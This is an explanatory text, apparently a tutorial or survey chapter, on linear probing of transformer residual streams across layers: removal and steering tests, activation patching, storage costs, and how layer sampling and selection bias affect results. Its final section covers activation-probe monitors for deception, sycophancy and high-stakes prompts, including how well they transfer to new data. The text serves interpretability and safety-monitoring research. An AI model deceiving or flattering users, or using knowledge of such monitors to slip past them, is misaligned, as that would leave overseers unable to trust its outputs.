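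A more general weakness of update probes is that they can detect a property in the update of a block that erases it. In the XOR example, the late block that subtracts |a + b| has an update of −2 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ. A probe on this update is therefore always right, even though the logistic probe on the snapshot drops to chance at the same layer. An update can also contain a copy of something an earlier block computed at another token, as in blocks 7 and 10 of the invented model.

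Comparing probe scores on a block's update with scores on the residual stream before and after the block shows whether the block writes or erases a property. The score on the stream goes from low to high if the block writes a property that was missing, and from high to low if it erases the property. Researchers can also probe the attention output and the feedforward output separately to see which one carries the property.

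Zhang and colleagues also tested whether later layers depend on these updates. They subtracted one layer's update from the input to a later layer, recomputed only that later layer, and measured how much its own update changed. Subtracting updates from the middle layers caused the largest changes. Because the subtraction removes everything the earlier layer wrote, it shows that later layers depend on the middle layers, but not that they depend on the rules.

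### Properties that a model has no need for

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode properties that can't help with their task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the decision.

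Probes could still read tense from the trained models. For one recurrent network, accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started from random values, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, but it stayed above chance and almost the same for both kinds of training.

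Ravichander and colleagues gave models an artificial task, comparing the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could tell whether a string contained a "c", although this was irrelevant to the task. Models with smaller vectors retained less of this information. The experiments used nonlinear probes on recurrent networks and sums of word embeddings, which are older than transformers, but the residual stream has even more room for information that a task doesn't need.

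### Removing a property

A researcher can test whether a model needs a property by removing it and seeing if the output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT-base in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, removed its directions from the vectors, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probe's accuracy was within one point of that from always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

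The table shows the results at the last layer, with the words visible to the model. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy, random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
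| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The part-of-speech result is good evidence of use, because removing random directions did much less damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back and retrained the output layer, word accuracy recovered completely. The evidence is weak for grammatical relations, because the method removed 738 of 768 dimensions and removing random ones was almost as harmful. The start of a phrase was easy to read, but removing it did no harm, so the output layer doesn't need it, though earlier layers may already have used it.

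Elazar and colleagues then removed properties at each layer in turn. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only toward the last layers. When the words were visible, probes could read part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11. Neither where probe accuracy rose nor how high it got would have predicted the layers where removal did the most damage.

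If removing a property has little effect, the model may still use it, because later blocks can restore it. In tests with visible words, Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech at one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. In the invented model, removing the property at the last token after block 7 has no effect, because block 10 copies it there again. Removing it after block 10, 11 or 12 changes the answer, but by block 13 the model has already used it, so removing it after that block has no effect. A researcher who tested only the onset layer would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

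The method also misses anything that a linear probe can't read. In the XOR example, the logistic probe finds nothing to remove, yet the block computes the answer. For linear probes, this contradicts Elazar and colleagues' claim that a model can't use a property if a probe performs at chance.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a case where removing a property from the residual stream would, on its own, wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use it. In small transformers trained on bracket sequences, a probe's predictions of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing depth from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder test sets, but cutting one attention link in layer 1, to the bracket that has to close next, made accuracy collapse. When the researchers edited the vectors that determine where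 attention goes, however, they found that the depth directions do help choose that link, so the model uses them even though it can manage without them in the residual stream.

Even when removing the probe direction changes the output, only part of that direction may be responsible. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and ranks them separately by how closely they match the probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that rank high on both lists changed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relies on.

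High probe scores at every layer are also a poor guide to which layers use a property. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes on two models that handle both images and text scored at least 0.999 at every layer. In Chameleon-7B, some layers mattered more to the output than others, and editing a single direction at one central layer had a selective effect. In BAGEL, editing one direction or a larger set had no selective effect, which suggests that the information overlaps with more general abilities.

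### Adding a direction

Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream to push the model toward a concept. If a probe's direction captures the signal the model uses, it should also work well for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. The main concepts were truthfulness, tested with true and false answers to trick questions, and sentiment, tested with restaurant and shop reviews.

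They compared a whole family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the within-class covariance, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that avoids noisy coordinates, as a good classifier does. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of Δμ.

Suppose the class means differ by (1, 1), and the within-class variance is 9 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. With λ = 0, the probe direction is proportional to (1, 9), which gives little weight to the noisy first coordinate. If the values are normally distributed within each class, this direction has an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for (1, 1). But the model's output may depend equally on both coordinates. In that case, adding a vector along (1, 9) changes the output only 78% as much as adding a vector of the same length along (1, 1).

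A stronger push also disturbs the model's other behavior. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much pushing along each direction changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences, then compared the directions at strengths that made this side effect equal.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for probing was closer to the classifier end than the best direction for steering was. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means, but on truthfulness they changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much. On sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the difference of means. Much of that success came from using different texts for probing and steering. With matched texts, the direction with λ equal to the average variance steered 22% to 54% as strongly as the difference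 of means.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds the same kind of gap between prediction and intervention in regression probes. Probes without a penalty on their weights predicted the target but failed as directions for interventions, even when a toy transformer's training data covered every possible case. Ridge regression probes, which include the penalty, closely matched directions found by optimizing interventions directly. Researchers usually choose the penalty for accuracy, but it also affects whether a probe's direction is useful for testing the model.

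Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths and found the same order in 59 of 60 cases. Their results for Llama also show that reading and steering can change differently with depth. Layer numbers start at 0, the AUROC is for the best probe in the family, and the steering effects are for the difference of means.

| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering effect | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering effect |
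|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.957 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

At layer 28, truthfulness is still almost as readable as at its peak, but steering has practically no effect, most likely because the model's ratings of the answers are already determined by then. The allowed side effect was set by the same relative push at each layer, so it varied somewhat across layers, but this is unlikely to explain the drop in steering effect from 0.455 to 0.011.

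The strong effect on sentiment in late layers may arise because the late blocks use the sentiment of the review, or because the added vector acts directly on the output. Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect by the odds of words such as "great" against words such as "terrible", and a vector added near the output can raise the score of "great" even if the late blocks don't normally use the review's sentiment. Adding a direction shows that the model responds to it, but not that the model's own signal along that direction has the same effect in an ordinary run.

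Steering in any direction may also change the behavior being measured, so a concept's effect can look larger than it is unless it is compared with that of a random direction. The third concept was whether the model was unable to answer a factual question. Among questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering toward "unknown" raised the share they declined by 18 to 44 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect accounted for 1 to 9 of those points.

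When steering has no effect, the steering method may be at fault. As a check on its method, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) specified in advance that steering Qwen3.5-4B at the point where it states its answer should change that answer. Steering there changed none of 400 answers, although the edit did reach the model and, elsewhere, altered the next token in 20 of 400 cases. The paper therefore does not treat the failure as evidence that the model ignores the probed information.

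### Swapping activations

The third kind of intervention replaces an activation with one from another run. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual procedure, called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in a controlled way, and during the second run inserts the residual stream from the first run at one layer. If the output changes to that of the first input, the inserted activation contains enough information to produce that output. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), swapping tests whether the information is enough to produce the behavior, while removal tests whether the model needs it.

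In the invented model, the first prompt could ask about Oslo and Bergen and the second about Oslo and Malmö. Inserting the first prompt's snapshot at the second city's token changes the second prompt's answer to "yes" at every layer up to 9, because block 10 copies the result from that token. At the last token, the swap works from layer 10 onward. These ranges show that the result moves between the tokens at block 10, but not where the model computes or uses it. The swap works at layer 2 of the second city's token because the snapshot identifies Bergen, and at layer 14 of the last token because the snapshot contains the answer.

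Swapping only the part of the snapshot that lies along a probe direction is more specific, but it can change the output even if no later block uses the property. Suppose the first coordinate encodes the property and no later block uses it, while the second is always 0 in ordinary runs but would change the output if it moved. The snapshots from the two runs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the probe direction is (1, 1), scaled to length one. The swap adds (1, 1) to the second snapshot and produces (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 in both original runs.

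According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that swaps can succeed through such dormant pathways, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. The example also shows why a researcher should check where the edited activation ends up, since neither run produces anything like (0, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range the model normally produces, and cites experiments that multiplied features by as much as 15. Inserting a whole snapshot from a real run avoids this at the position being edited, though the combination with the other positions may still be unusual.

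A successful swap also provides evidence only about the output that the researcher measured. In the Qwen3.5-4B study, researchers replaced whole layer 20 snapshots just before the model mentioned a candidate answer in its reasoning. This often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but had little visible effect on its final answer.

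## Probing every layer or a sample of layers

A researcher can probe a sample of layers, often at a regular stride, instead of sweeping all of them. Sampling saves storage and time, but it can miss a narrow peak or put an onset in the wrong place. Because the scores are noisy, the highest one tends to exaggerate how readable the property is. This exaggeration grows with the number of layers probed, so it is worse in a full sweep.

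### The cost of saving snapshots

One forward pass computes the residual stream after every block, so running the model costs the same for one probed layer as for all of them. The extra expense of a sweep lies in storing the snapshots, moving them between disk and memory, and fitting the probes. The space they take up is

storage = examples × tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

A 16-bit number takes two bytes. For 10,000 prompts, the formula gives:

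| Tokens saved per prompt | Layers saved | Width | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the last) | 32 | 4,096 | 2.6 GB |
| 500 | 32 | 4,096 | 1.3 TB |
| 500 | 80 | 8,192 | 6.6 TB |
| 500 | 8 of 80 | 8,192 | 0.66 TB |

The first two rows use the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. Its last-token snapshots fit in a laptop's memory, so sampling layers would save almost no space. Keeping one layer in ten saves six terabytes for an 80-layer model at 500 tokens per prompt.

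Disk space is cheap. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) stored 413.69 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. At that rate, 6.6 TB would cost less than $160 a month. The project used two H100 GPUs to compute the activations, but one A100, an older model, could train the probes from the saved files within two hours.

Applying the probes takes little compute compared with running a model. A linear probe with one output needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, so probing every layer takes 2 × layers × width operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of about 377,000 operations for 46 layers and a width of 4,096. A language model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token.

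Some probes can be fitted without saving activations. The difference of class means needs only a running sum per class and layer, about 1 MB for two classes and 32 layers of width 4,096 at four bytes per number. Ridge regression needs a running table of products between coordinates, about 2.1 GB for the same 32 layers. A second pass, over the held-out prompts, then gives the scores. Logistic regression can't be fitted from running totals like these, because its fitting procedure goes over the examples many times.

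### Saving activations or recomputing them

Researchers who build probes for deployed models disagree about whether to save activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, recommend saving them to disk. Their probes read one layer near the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They ran the model on TPUs, Google's AI processors, and saved the activations. They could then train each new probe on a small TPU machine and evaluate it on ordinary processors without loading the full model again, which made trying new probe designs much faster. Training also went through the data 1,000 times, so it helped to load the data only once.

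Cunningham and colleagues instead recommend recomputing the activations during probe training. Their probes read all layers together, and moving that much data out of the processor's fast memory took far longer than running the model again. The researchers could also train several versions of a probe on the activations from each pass, so they didn't have to rerun the model for each version.

Kramár and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the number of layers, since an all-layer probe multiplies both the storage and the loading time. A layer sweep produces just as much data, but each probe uses only one layer. In the 6.6 TB example, a single layer takes 82 GB, which fits in the memory of a large server. If the files are sorted by layer, the researcher can load each layer once and fit its probe. Training an all-layer probe would mean reading the full 6.6 TB on every pass through the data,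 which takes almost two hours at one gigabyte per second, or 76 days for 1,000 passes.

Long prompts are hard to handle even when probing one layer. At a width of 8,192, the activations for a million-token prompt take up 16.4 GB per layer. Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit their long evaluation prompts on one TPU machine, so they split the prompts across many ordinary processors. For training, they had to reload the activations in batches on every pass. They took batches from each dataset in turn to keep the mixture steady, and a custom loading pipeline improved their use of the TPUs about fivefold. They found that training on long prompts costs more than ten times as much for similar results, and they left long prompts out of their main training data.

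Whether to save activations also depends on how often they will be reused. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes software for training cross-layer transcoders, which are networks that reproduce the outputs of the feedforward parts from their inputs at all layers. When training used the activations several times, saving them was much more efficient than recomputing them, but it typically took several terabytes. Rounding each number to 8 bits and compressing the files reduced the storage by a factor of up to 3.6, which would shrink the 1.3 TB in the table to about 0.4 TB. Rounding could blur a weak signal, and comparing probes on rounded and unrounded activations at a few layers first would show whether it does.

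Other interpretability methods need far more data than probes. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for its Gemma 3 models. That is nearly 17,000 times the 6.6 TB in the example.

### When a full sweep is expensive

Probing every layer for one property at one token position takes little compute, so there is little reason to probe only a sample. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends scanning all layers of each model because the scan takes only "one forward pass and a handful of probe fits". A study needs more compute when it uses every token, many properties or interventions.

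The number of fits is the product of the numbers of properties, layers, cross-validation folds and penalty settings. Tikhomirova and Wulff's 58 word properties, in a 64-layer model with five folds and ten penalties, would take 185,600 fits, and a control with shuffled labels would double that. Ridge regression can avoid most of this work if all the properties describe the same texts. Its slowest step depends only on the snapshots, so the researcher does it once per layer and fold, or 320 times, and reuses the result for every property and penalty. If each property has its own texts, the model also has to process all of them.

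Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, list the bottlenecks in a more demanding study. They asked six models to find paths through small binary trees, then probed every layer for the depth of each node and the distance between pairs of nodes. The models could write up to 2,000 tokens per response, and saving snapshots while they wrote increased both memory use and running time. Every layer needed its own principal components and table of distances, and the size of that table grows with the square of the number of nodes. They also tried four sizes of probe, so the 48-layer model alone required 192 distance probes. Storing the probes and results was also a problem.

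Interventions are the best reason to sample, because each layer's edit needs its own run instead of sharing a single forward pass. The run can start from the edited layer, since the edit doesn't affect earlier blocks. Even so, editing after each of 32 blocks in turn takes 496 block computations per prompt, equivalent to 15.5 full passes. To show how the edits change a written answer, the model must also write a new answer for every layer. Dawes and colleagues generated new answers at one chosen layer per model. For their sweeps over all layers, they kept the answer fixed and measured how much each edit changed the scores of its tokens.

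### What a sample can miss

Suppose a researcher probes layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32 of a 32-block model. The score is below the threshold at layer 16 and above it at layer 24, so the onset could be any of the eight layers from 17 to 24. If the score only rises with depth, three more probes are enough to find the onset, because each probe, starting with layer 20, halves the number of candidates. This takes eight probes in total instead of 33.

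Even without the evenly spaced probes, halving would work if the score is below the threshold at layer 0 and above it at layer 32. Five more probes would then reduce the 32 candidates to one. The evenly spaced probes are useful mainly because they can reveal drops in the curve.

Sampled layers can miss a bump in the probe's score. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed for the last letter of a word at the end of a prompt that asked for it. The score had a bump at about 10% of the depth and rose again after the halfway point. In a 32-block model, 10% is about layer 3, between the sampled layers 0 and 8. If the score passed the threshold at layer 3, fell below it by layer 8 and passed it again at layer 20, the halving search, which repeatedly halves the range of layers to find the onset, would report layer 20. A wrong comparison caused by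 noise can also send the search into the wrong half.

Sampling can also miss a narrow peak. If k consecutive layers score well and the sample takes every s-th layer from a random starting point, it includes at least one of them with probability k/s, or always if k is at least s. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) probed every layer of four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters for signs that a request lacks information the model needs. It trained the probes on several subject areas and tested them on another, and only one to four layers scored within 0.02 of the best. Sampling every eighth layer would have a 12.5% chance of including a single such layer and a 50% chance of including one from a run of four.

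In the same study, the choice of layers hardly mattered on a task whose training and test conversations had the same structure. AUROC was between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer of all four models except the embedding. A stride that is fine enough for one test can therefore be too coarse for another, even with the same models and a similar property.

The best layer can also be close to the input, where an evenly spaced sample has few points. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* probed GPT-2 Small and BERT-base for social bias. On the harder version of the data, layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias. A sample of layers 0, 4, 8 and 12 would miss both layers. The last layer was never best, and using the best layer instead raised AUROC by 0.009 to 0.060. On the easier version, AUROC was close to 1 at every depth, so the choice of layer made little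 difference.

### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% at every layer and the test set has 215 items. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 215) = 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of five scores would average about 83.2%, and the highest of 32 would average about 85.6%. The sweep would seem to have found a better layer, although all the layers are equally good.

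Probes at neighboring layers tend to fail on the same items, because they share a test set and one block usually changes the residual stream only moderately. If the errors at every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.75, the exaggeration would be half as large as with independent errors, about 1.6 points for five layers and 2.8 for 32. In practice, neighboring layers are more alike than distant ones, so 32 adjacent layers provide fewer than 32 independent chances for a lucky score. This further narrows the gap between testing every layer and testing a sample.

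To compare two layers, the researcher should look at the items on which their probes disagree. Suppose the probes for layers 17 and 18 disagree on 20 of the 215 items, with the layer 18 probe right on 12 of them and the layer 17 probe right on eight. Layer 18's accuracy is then 1.9 points higher. If the layers were equally good, the standard error of the difference would be √20/215, or 2.1 points, so this difference is no reason to prefer layer 18.

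Noise can also make the onset appear too early. For a property with two equally common values, a probe on an unreadable layer averages 50% accuracy, and with 215 items it exceeds the 55% threshold about 7% of the time. If the first 15 layers are all unreadable and their errors are independent, a full sweep has about a two in three chance of finding a false onset among them, compared with about one in five for a sample of layers 4, 8 and 12. Both chances are lower if the errors are correlated. Requiring two neighboring layers to pass the threshold also reduces false onsets, but correlated errors make this less effective.

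Choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting its score on another avoids a biased peak. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect of doing this in six models of brain-wave recordings, with both trained and random weights, on three benchmarks. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In nine of the 36 cases, a middle layer had appeared to beat the model's output only because the layer was chosen on the test data. The advantage of a middle layer held up in 11 cases. The largest advantage, 0.202, also appeared with random weights, so it came from the architecture.

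With a small dataset, the chosen layer can change from one split to the next. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) probed layers 29 to 36 to predict, before a model wrote code, whether that code would be correct. Cross-validation within each training set selected the layer and penalty. Over 50 splits, it selected layer 30 in 16, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight. The scores of layer 30 and its neighbors were statistically indistinguishable. Layer 29 was also the lowest layer saved, so the best layer may be below the sampled range.

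A correction for multiple comparisons only tests whether there is any signal at all. *Knowing When Not to Answer* divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 49, the largest number of layers in its four-model comparison. Its weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, is about 7.2 standard errors above guessing and easily passes this stricter threshold. Trying many layers therefore can't explain the signal, though it may still have raised the score.

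The direction of the bias also matters. The same study found that some probes transferred poorly to new subject areas, even though the researchers picked the best layer for each area. Picking the best layer can only raise those scores, so it can't explain the poor transfer. Dawes and colleagues, however, report good scores at the best layer for each model and probe size, and acknowledge that these may be too optimistic without held-out layer selection.

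### Sixteen categories and 215 prompts

A full sweep gives a score at every layer, but the data may not support conclusions that precise. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on the residual streams of four instruction-tuned models to find where each of 16 kinds of task becomes readable, using 215 prompts in total. Some kinds, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable earlier than others. The models also differed near the output, where accuracy dropped in Mistral-7B.

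Bouwens sorts the results into early, middle and late layers and doesn't rely on an exact ranking of the 16 categories. One reason is statistical power. To test whether two models put the categories in the same order, a researcher computes a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. A standard approximation for the smallest correlation that a study will detect 80% of the time is

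tanh(2.8 / √(n − 3))

where n is the number of categories. With 16 categories this gives 0.65, the figure Bouwens reports. Weaker agreement between models would often go unnoticed. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the same reliability would take about 85 categories.

This formula doesn't include the number of layers. Probing every layer can show more precisely where each category becomes readable, but there are still only 16 categories to compare. The positions are also noisy, because each category has about 13 prompts and a single prompt changes its accuracy by at least seven points.

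The other reason is that the ranking depends on how the activations are prepared. Bouwens's default method rescales each coordinate using its mean and spread. The ranking from raw activations correlated at only 0.287 with the default ranking, and scaling each snapshot to length one lowered this to 0.101. The models, prompts and layers were the same, so if the network had a fixed order of categories, the rankings should have agreed much more closely. With 16 categories, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

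Since the conclusions concern thirds of the network, a sample of layers might have been enough. In a 32-block model, probing every fourth layer, starting with the embedding, gives nine layers, three in each third. Four such models would need 36 probes instead of 128. A full sweep would be better for checking a pattern like Mistral's late drop, because several low scores in a row are more convincing than one.

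### Twelve layers in sixteen models

Acharya and colleagues compared 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 11 tasks about the letters in a word. They probed 12 evenly spaced layers in each model, including the embedding and the last layer. Information at the final token of a question about a word may already have been stored with the word, or it may appear only because of the question. To distinguish these cases, they also probed the word itself in a sentence that contained no question.

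An earlier version of the analysis probed every fourth layer and reported the highest score. With a fixed stride, that score is chosen from more layers in deeper models. Counting the embedding, a 28-block model has eight such layers and a 48-block model has 13. Suppose the true accuracy is 70% at every layer. With 800 examples and independent errors, the highest score would on average be about 2.3 points too high in the smaller model and 2.7 points too high in the larger one. Deeper models usually have more parameters, so this difference could look like an effect of model size.

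Probing 12 layers in every model removes this advantage. To reduce the remaining bias, Acharya and colleagues divided the words into three groups and, for each group, chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the other two. The highest score across all layers was 0.001 to 0.019 above the score from this method, depending on the task, and the gap did not grow with depth. Accuracy on each task changed by −0.021 to +0.004 from the earlier version. Part of this change may come from the fitting procedure, which they also revised.

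The test labels could indirectly influence the choice of layer. If the groups are A, B and C, the layer for A depends on accuracy on B and C, but the probe tested on B was trained on A and C. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this and take 0.019 as an indication of how much layer selection could matter.

Probing a fixed number of layers leaves wider gaps in deeper models. Twelve evenly spaced layers leave 11 gaps, each 2.5 layers wide in a 28-block model and 4.4 layers wide in a 48-block model, so a peak two layers wide is easier to miss in the deeper model.

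Sampling 12 layers was enough to support the main result. For four of the tasks, asking the question raised probe accuracy at the end of the prompt more in larger models. This growth with model size remained when the researchers used only layers from the second half of the network, and disappeared when they used only the first quarter. These ranges contain about six and three of the sampled layers, so the conclusion doesn't rest on a single layer. The researchers needed to separate early layers from late ones because the early bump in accuracy was about the same height in all models and was sometimes the highest point in small models. Comparing peak scores would have mixed the early signal with the late one.

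The sampled layers were too far apart to establish whether the late signal starts earlier in larger models, though it seemed to in one comparison. When the task was to find a word's most frequent letter, with three examples in the prompt, the late signal overtook the signal at the word itself at a median relative depth of 0.77 in the eight smaller models and 0.59 in the eight larger ones. This difference is only about two gaps between sampled layers. The other three comparisons showed the same tendency but were not significant, and Acharya and colleagues did not count the pattern as a finding.

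### A coarse search followed by a fine one

If all the snapshots fit on disk, the simplest approach is to save every layer and choose among them on validation data. Otherwise, a researcher can start with a sample and fill in the layers that matter:

1. **Set the test data aside and define the question.** Locating a property in a third of the network takes fewer layers than finding its exact onset. Any threshold should be fixed at this point.
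2. **Check the token position on a few prompts.** Saving one token per prompt makes a mistake costly, because the right snapshots can't be recovered from the file. Acharya and colleagues at first read the wrong token in the Gemma-2 models, whose tokenizer adds padding on the left, and had to run them again.
3. **Probe a coarse sample.** It should include the embedding, the last layer and at least one layer in the first tenth of the network. When comparing models, use the same relative depths in each. A cheap probe is enough here. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used the difference of class means to scan 32 layers and checked the curve against logistic regression.
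4. **Probe every layer where the curve changes.** For a peak, this means all the layers between the sampled neighbors on either side. For an onset, it means the gap where the score crosses the threshold. Halving is safe only if the curve rises steadily. A few extra probes in other gaps can catch a peak that the sample missed.
5. **Choose the layer without the test data.** If several layers are statistically tied, a rule fixed in advance should decide, such as taking the earliest.
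6. **Refit the chosen probe and test it once.** The report should also state the number of layers tried, counting both rounds.

To probe for places and dates, Barenholtz trained a probe at each sampled layer on 80% of the training data and compared the layers on the other 20%. Barenholtz then fitted a new probe at the best layer to all the training data and scored it once on the test data. For the tests on held-out continents, Barenholtz fixed layer 19 in advance. Comparing layers on the training data would have been unfair for those tests, because that data contained places from every continent, including the held-out ones.

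In the 80-layer example, a first round at every tenth layer, from 10 to 80, takes 0.66 TB. If layer 50 scores highest, the second round adds the 18 unprobed layers between 40 and 60, which take another 1.5 TB. The total is 2.1 TB instead of 6.6 TB, but the model has to process all the prompts twice because the first run didn't save activations from those 18 layers.

Saving every layer for a small share of the prompts is often a better first round. With 500 of the 10,000 prompts, all 80 layers take up 0.33 TB, half as much as the coarse sample. The scores are noisier, but they cover every layer, so a narrow peak can show up if it is high enough to stand out. The researcher can then save only the promising layers for the remaining prompts, and the model processes each prompt just once.

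## Choosing layers for a probe that must detect something

A monitor that flags deceptive answers or hidden attacks needs a layer, or a set of layers, where a probe ranks dangerous texts above harmless ones, including texts unlike those in the training data. The model doesn't have to compute the property there, and a layer where the probe performs slightly worse than at the best layer is good enough. The designer can fix a depth in advance, sweep the layers of each model, choose layers using a signal in the activations that needs no labels, or read every layer at once.

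### A fixed depth

The cheapest rule is to read every model at the same relative depth. Odonnat and colleagues tested such rules in more than 144,000 probe evaluations. More than 54,000 of these were on nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. For each model, they averaged the test accuracy over all tasks and compared it with the accuracy of a probe on the residual stream after the last block. The last three columns show the change in percentage points:

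| Model | Stream, last layer (%) | Stream at 60% depth | Normalized feedforward input at 60% depth | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
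| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

On these tasks, where the probe read within a block mattered more than the depth of the block. Reading the residual stream at 60% depth gained only 0.5 points on average and made the smallest Llama model worse. Reading the normalized input to the feedforward sublayer at the same depth gained 2.4 points, or 86% of the gain from the best location. Reading the residual stream at the best layer for each model achieved only 39% of the best location's gain.

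Averaging over tokens may explain part of the advantage of normalized input. The probes received the average of all token vectors in a text, and in the raw stream a few long vectors can dominate that average. For example, the average of (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which almost hides the second token. Rescaling both vectors to length one first gives an average of (0.5, 0.5). A detector that reads a single token does no averaging, so normalization could help it less.

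The 86% is also somewhat optimistic, because Odonnat and colleagues chose this location after seeing the test accuracy of the same models. The best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the Llama and Gemma models, and 60% is the midpoint. The best depth could be different in another model family. The "best location" is the best for the average of 24 tasks, so a sweep for one particular task might gain more. The fixed rule beat the last-layer stream in 78% of the 216 combinations of model and task.

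The rule doesn't hold for image models, where the best fixed choice was the hidden feedforward activations of the last block. These recovered 42% of the possible gain. For probes trained on clean images and tested on corrupted ones, the best layer moved closer to the input as the corruption got worse. If language models behave similarly, a layer chosen on clean examples could be too deep for the unusual inputs that a monitor must handle.

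### Sweeping each model on held-out data

A sweep adapts the choice of layer to the model and the behavior. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses a sweep that takes little compute to build detectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The researchers averaged the activations over the relevant tokens of each training text and used the difference of class means to score every layer by cross-validation. They then chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, without using the test data.

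The table shows the chosen layers and the AUROC of the best of five probes at each. The familiar test data comes from the same source as the training data.

| Behavior | Chosen layer (of 32) | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 (two test sets) |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.976 | 0.879 |

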